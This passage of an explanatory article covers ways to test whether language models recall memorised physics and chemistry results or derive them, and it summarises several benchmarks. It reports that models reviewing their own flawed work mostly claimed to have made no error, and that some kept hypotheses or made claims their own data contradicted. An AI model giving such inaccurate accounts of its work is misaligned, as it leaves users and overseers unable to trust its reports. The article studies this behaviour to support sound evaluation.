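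The researchers first tested what the models had memorised by asking for values without giving examples and checking which digits were right. A model that recalls a value will usually get the first two digits right, while a model with only a rough estimate may get the first right but will then get the second right only about one time in ten. For comparison, the researchers included atomic weights and boiling points, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, and a 2025 set of antiviral measurements, which could not have been.

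| Values | First three digits right | Second digit right when the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia | 42.2% | 81.7% |
| Solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.33% | 11.6% |
| Atomisation energy | 0.16% | 17.8% |
| Antiviral measurements from 2025 | 0.13% | 9.3% |

The three main datasets look like the antiviral one, so the models had probably not memorised them, even though all three date from before 2018. The figure for atomisation energy is 17.8% because the second digits in that dataset are unevenly spread. Any user with a table of reference values can run this check. A model that matches a measured property to three digits without the data to compute it has probably recalled the value.

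The researchers then tested the disguises on the boiling points. With the property named, a model that got the first digit right also got the second right 87% of the time. Hiding the name lowered this only to 83%, probably because the models could identify boiling points from the example values. Rescaling the values lowered it to 52% with the name and 27% without. It fell to 13%, close to chance, only after the researchers also disguised the structures. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 79% on rescaled values when the property was named, so it must have recalled the boiling points and worked out the conversion from the examples. Hiding the property's name therefore does little to prevent recall, and strong models can still rely on recall when the values are rescaled.

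The full disguise had very different effects across the main datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation for solubility fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 (1 would be perfect). For lipophilicity it fell from 0.72 to 0.35, so there the model had relied on what it knew about chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on atomisation energy, from about 0.06 to 0.44, which suggests that its existing knowledge had been making its predictions worse. Under the full disguise, none of these models, which are now old, clearly beat a simple regression on how often each character appears in the structure text.

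Names often give a solver necessary information, as in Jang and colleagues' vocabulary test, so a fair disguised version of the cooling problem would state the law: "The level of a florp falls at a rate proportional to its height above a fixed base. It reads 80, 50 and 35 at times 0, 10 and 20. When does it read 30?" The answer is still 25.8. The test requires only some rewriting, and a model that passes doesn't need the word "cooling" to do the calculation.

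### Changing the law or a constant

A user can also alter the physics so that a remembered formula gives the wrong answer. The easiest change to check is a different constant. A stone takes 2 seconds to fall 19.6 metres if gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the prompt sets gravity at 4.9, the answer should be 2.83 seconds, and a model that still answers 2 has used the familiar 9.8.

For the cooling object, the prompt could describe an imaginary world in which heat loss is proportional to the square of the excess temperature. The same three readings then imply that the surroundings are at −10 °C and give the other curve mentioned earlier, T = −10 + 90/(1 + 0.05t), which reaches 20 °C after 40 minutes. A model that answers "never" has used Newton's law instead of the stated one. A correct answer shows that the model can work from the law it was given. The main drawback is that the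 user has to solve the altered problem first.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) set a harder version of this test in July. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of three invented or outdated worlds from everyday descriptions, write them as usable rules and then predict new cases. Each model made five attempts per world.

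In the first world, an object's speed is proportional to the force on it, so a steady push gives a steady speed. Six of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Another three, all by GPT-5.5, had the physics right but failed because the rules were badly organised. Four of Gemini's five attempts reintroduced the standard law, in which force produces acceleration. Six attempts also passed in the second world, which follows Aristotle's physics.

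No attempt passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models made 60 numerical predictions there. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model applied the 1% loss to energy. For example, a weight that starts out swinging 10 cm either way on a spring should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Shrinking the energy by 1% a second instead gives 6.1 cm, because a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. Checking only that the swing got smaller would miss this error.

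Zhang also had the models review their own work. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a physics error, the model reported making none. Five attempts per model in each world are too few to rank the models reliably.

### Discovering an equation or remembering it

Memorisation is a particular problem when researchers test whether models can discover equations from data. If the data come from a textbook law, a model can recognise the variables and write down the law without using the data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that on well-known physics equations the models' errors dropped suddenly instead of shrinking gradually as the search went on, and they took this as a sign of recall.

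Their benchmark has 239 problems, of which 111 rewrite known equations in unfamiliar forms. Newton's law of cooling, for example, normally gives an object's temperature. Someone could rearrange it to give the temperature of the surroundings, where T₀ is the object's starting temperature:

T_env = (T − T₀·exp(−kt))/(1 − exp(−kt))

The other 128 problems add invented terms to scientific models. In 2025, the best method found the right equation in 31.5% of the rewritten problems and 28.1% of those with invented terms.

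More recent results on this benchmark mostly come from small models. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (May 2026) reported that every method it tested found the right equation less than 10% of the time. *L2G-SR* (2026) lists results for LLM-SR, a method in which a language model proposes equations as programs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LLM-SR's predictions were close enough on 34% of the rewritten problems but only 7% of the invented physics ones. In *RISR* (2026), LLM-SR's predictions were within 1% on 36% of tasks, but within 0.1% on only 14%. Tightening the tolerance can expose a fitted equation, because the exact equation with accurate constants would normally pass at both levels.

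Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, object that a model can still recall a known law and rearrange it. They altered the laws, for example by changing an exponent in the law of gravity, and had models choose experiments to run in a simulation. The benchmark has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In October 2025, GPT-5 found the altered law in 72.9% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0% and GPT-4.1 in 5.3%.

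*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer scores. Muse-Glimmer-30B found the altered law in 66.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 37.7%. The scores rose to 72.1% and 53.0% when the models kept a record of their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each.

A model that scores low on altered laws may not have fallen back on the original ones. Yu and colleagues examined 243 attempts by a smaller Gemini model. In 25% of them, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it.

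The most useful current figures for leading models come from Huang and colleagues, who added new terms to published laws and had 14 models run simulated experiments. The models recovered the published part 92% of the time for laws that every model remembered, and 61% of the time for laws that no model could write down from the variable names alone. On average, they recovered the complete altered law only 12–13% of the time, whether or not they remembered the original, though GPT-6 did so 42% of the time.

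One task used the Beer–Lambert law, which relates a solution's concentration to how much light it absorbs. All 14 models recovered the published law, and none found the complete altered version. Before asking a model to find an equation in data, a scientist can ask it for the standard formula without showing it the data. If the model gives the same formula after seeing the data, the data may have contributed little.

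Accurate predictions don't show that an answer was derived, either. In a separate test on real data, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same task. The formula that predicted better was also the more scientifically valid one in 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, barely better than chance. In a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that doesn't exist. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tested models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction errors there, but usually not the best explanations. It and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed about half of the worlds.

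### A pair of problems on either side of a limit

A user can test whether a model checks that a formula applies by asking two questions that differ only in a condition the formula depends on. In the cooling problem, for example, the fan could run throughout in one version and stop at 20 minutes in the other, halving the cooling rate from then on. The correct answers are 25.8 and 31.7 minutes, so a model that gives 25.8 for both has missed the change.

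This test takes the most preparation, because the user has to know where the limit is and the right answer on each side. The two answers also need to differ clearly, or a model that ignores the change will still look correct. A pass shows only that the model handles this particular limit.

### Harder problems, missing information and slips

A model can fail a changed problem for reasons unrelated to recall or fitting, such as the new version being harder. Muse-Glimmer-30B found 94% of the easiest altered laws in NewtonBench when it could test each law directly, but 76% when the same laws were part of a complex system, even though they were equally unfamiliar in both cases. Adding a version that supplies the right formula, as Ran and colleagues did, shows whether the calculation itself is the obstacle.

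It also helps to pair each real problem with invented versions that require the same steps. *MemoReason* takes 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions each and creates ten invented versions of each introduction, changing the names and numbers but keeping the steps needed to answer. An earlier benchmark used different questions for its real and invented documents, so a gap in scores could have come from the questions. With matched pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score still fell from 95.7% on the real documents to 92.3% on the invented ones. In general, models did worst when only about half of the details had changed, so a disguised problem should change all of them.

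A changed problem may also lack the information needed to solve it. Before blaming the model, the user should check that a person could solve the new version from the text alone.

Finally, a model can derive an answer correctly but make an arithmetic error. The value of a wrong answer often shows the cause. If a model answers 28.7 minutes for 22 °C several times, it is almost certainly using the straight line. If its wrong answers are all different, arithmetic errors are more likely. In *MemoReason*, only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented documents repeated the answer from the real document, so direct recall explained few of the errors.

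When the wrong answers show no pattern, the user has to compare success rates, which takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose a model gets 95% of the original problems right and 70% of the changed ones. A standard estimate of the number of trials needed for each version is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real and a 20% chance of missing one that is. Here

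n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.21)/0.0625 ≈ 32

so the comparison takes about 64 trials in total. Deciding whether a single success rate is closer to 95% or 70% takes fewer. If the user runs 20 trials and allows up to three errors, a model with a true rate of 95% will pass 98% of the time and a model with a true rate of 70% will pass 11% of the time. Five trials are too few, since the weaker model has a 17% chance of getting all five right.

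The trials should use different numbers, because repeating one problem measures only how consistently the model answers it. If each original problem is paired with a changed version, only the pairs in which the model gets one right and the other wrong are informative. Suppose that, out of 30 pairs, the model gets only the original right in eight and only the changed version right in one. If the change made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

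A user checking a single answer can avoid most of this work by choosing a case where the law and the likely fit give very different results. At 22 °C they differ by 20 minutes, so two or three attempts are usually enough to tell which one the model is using.
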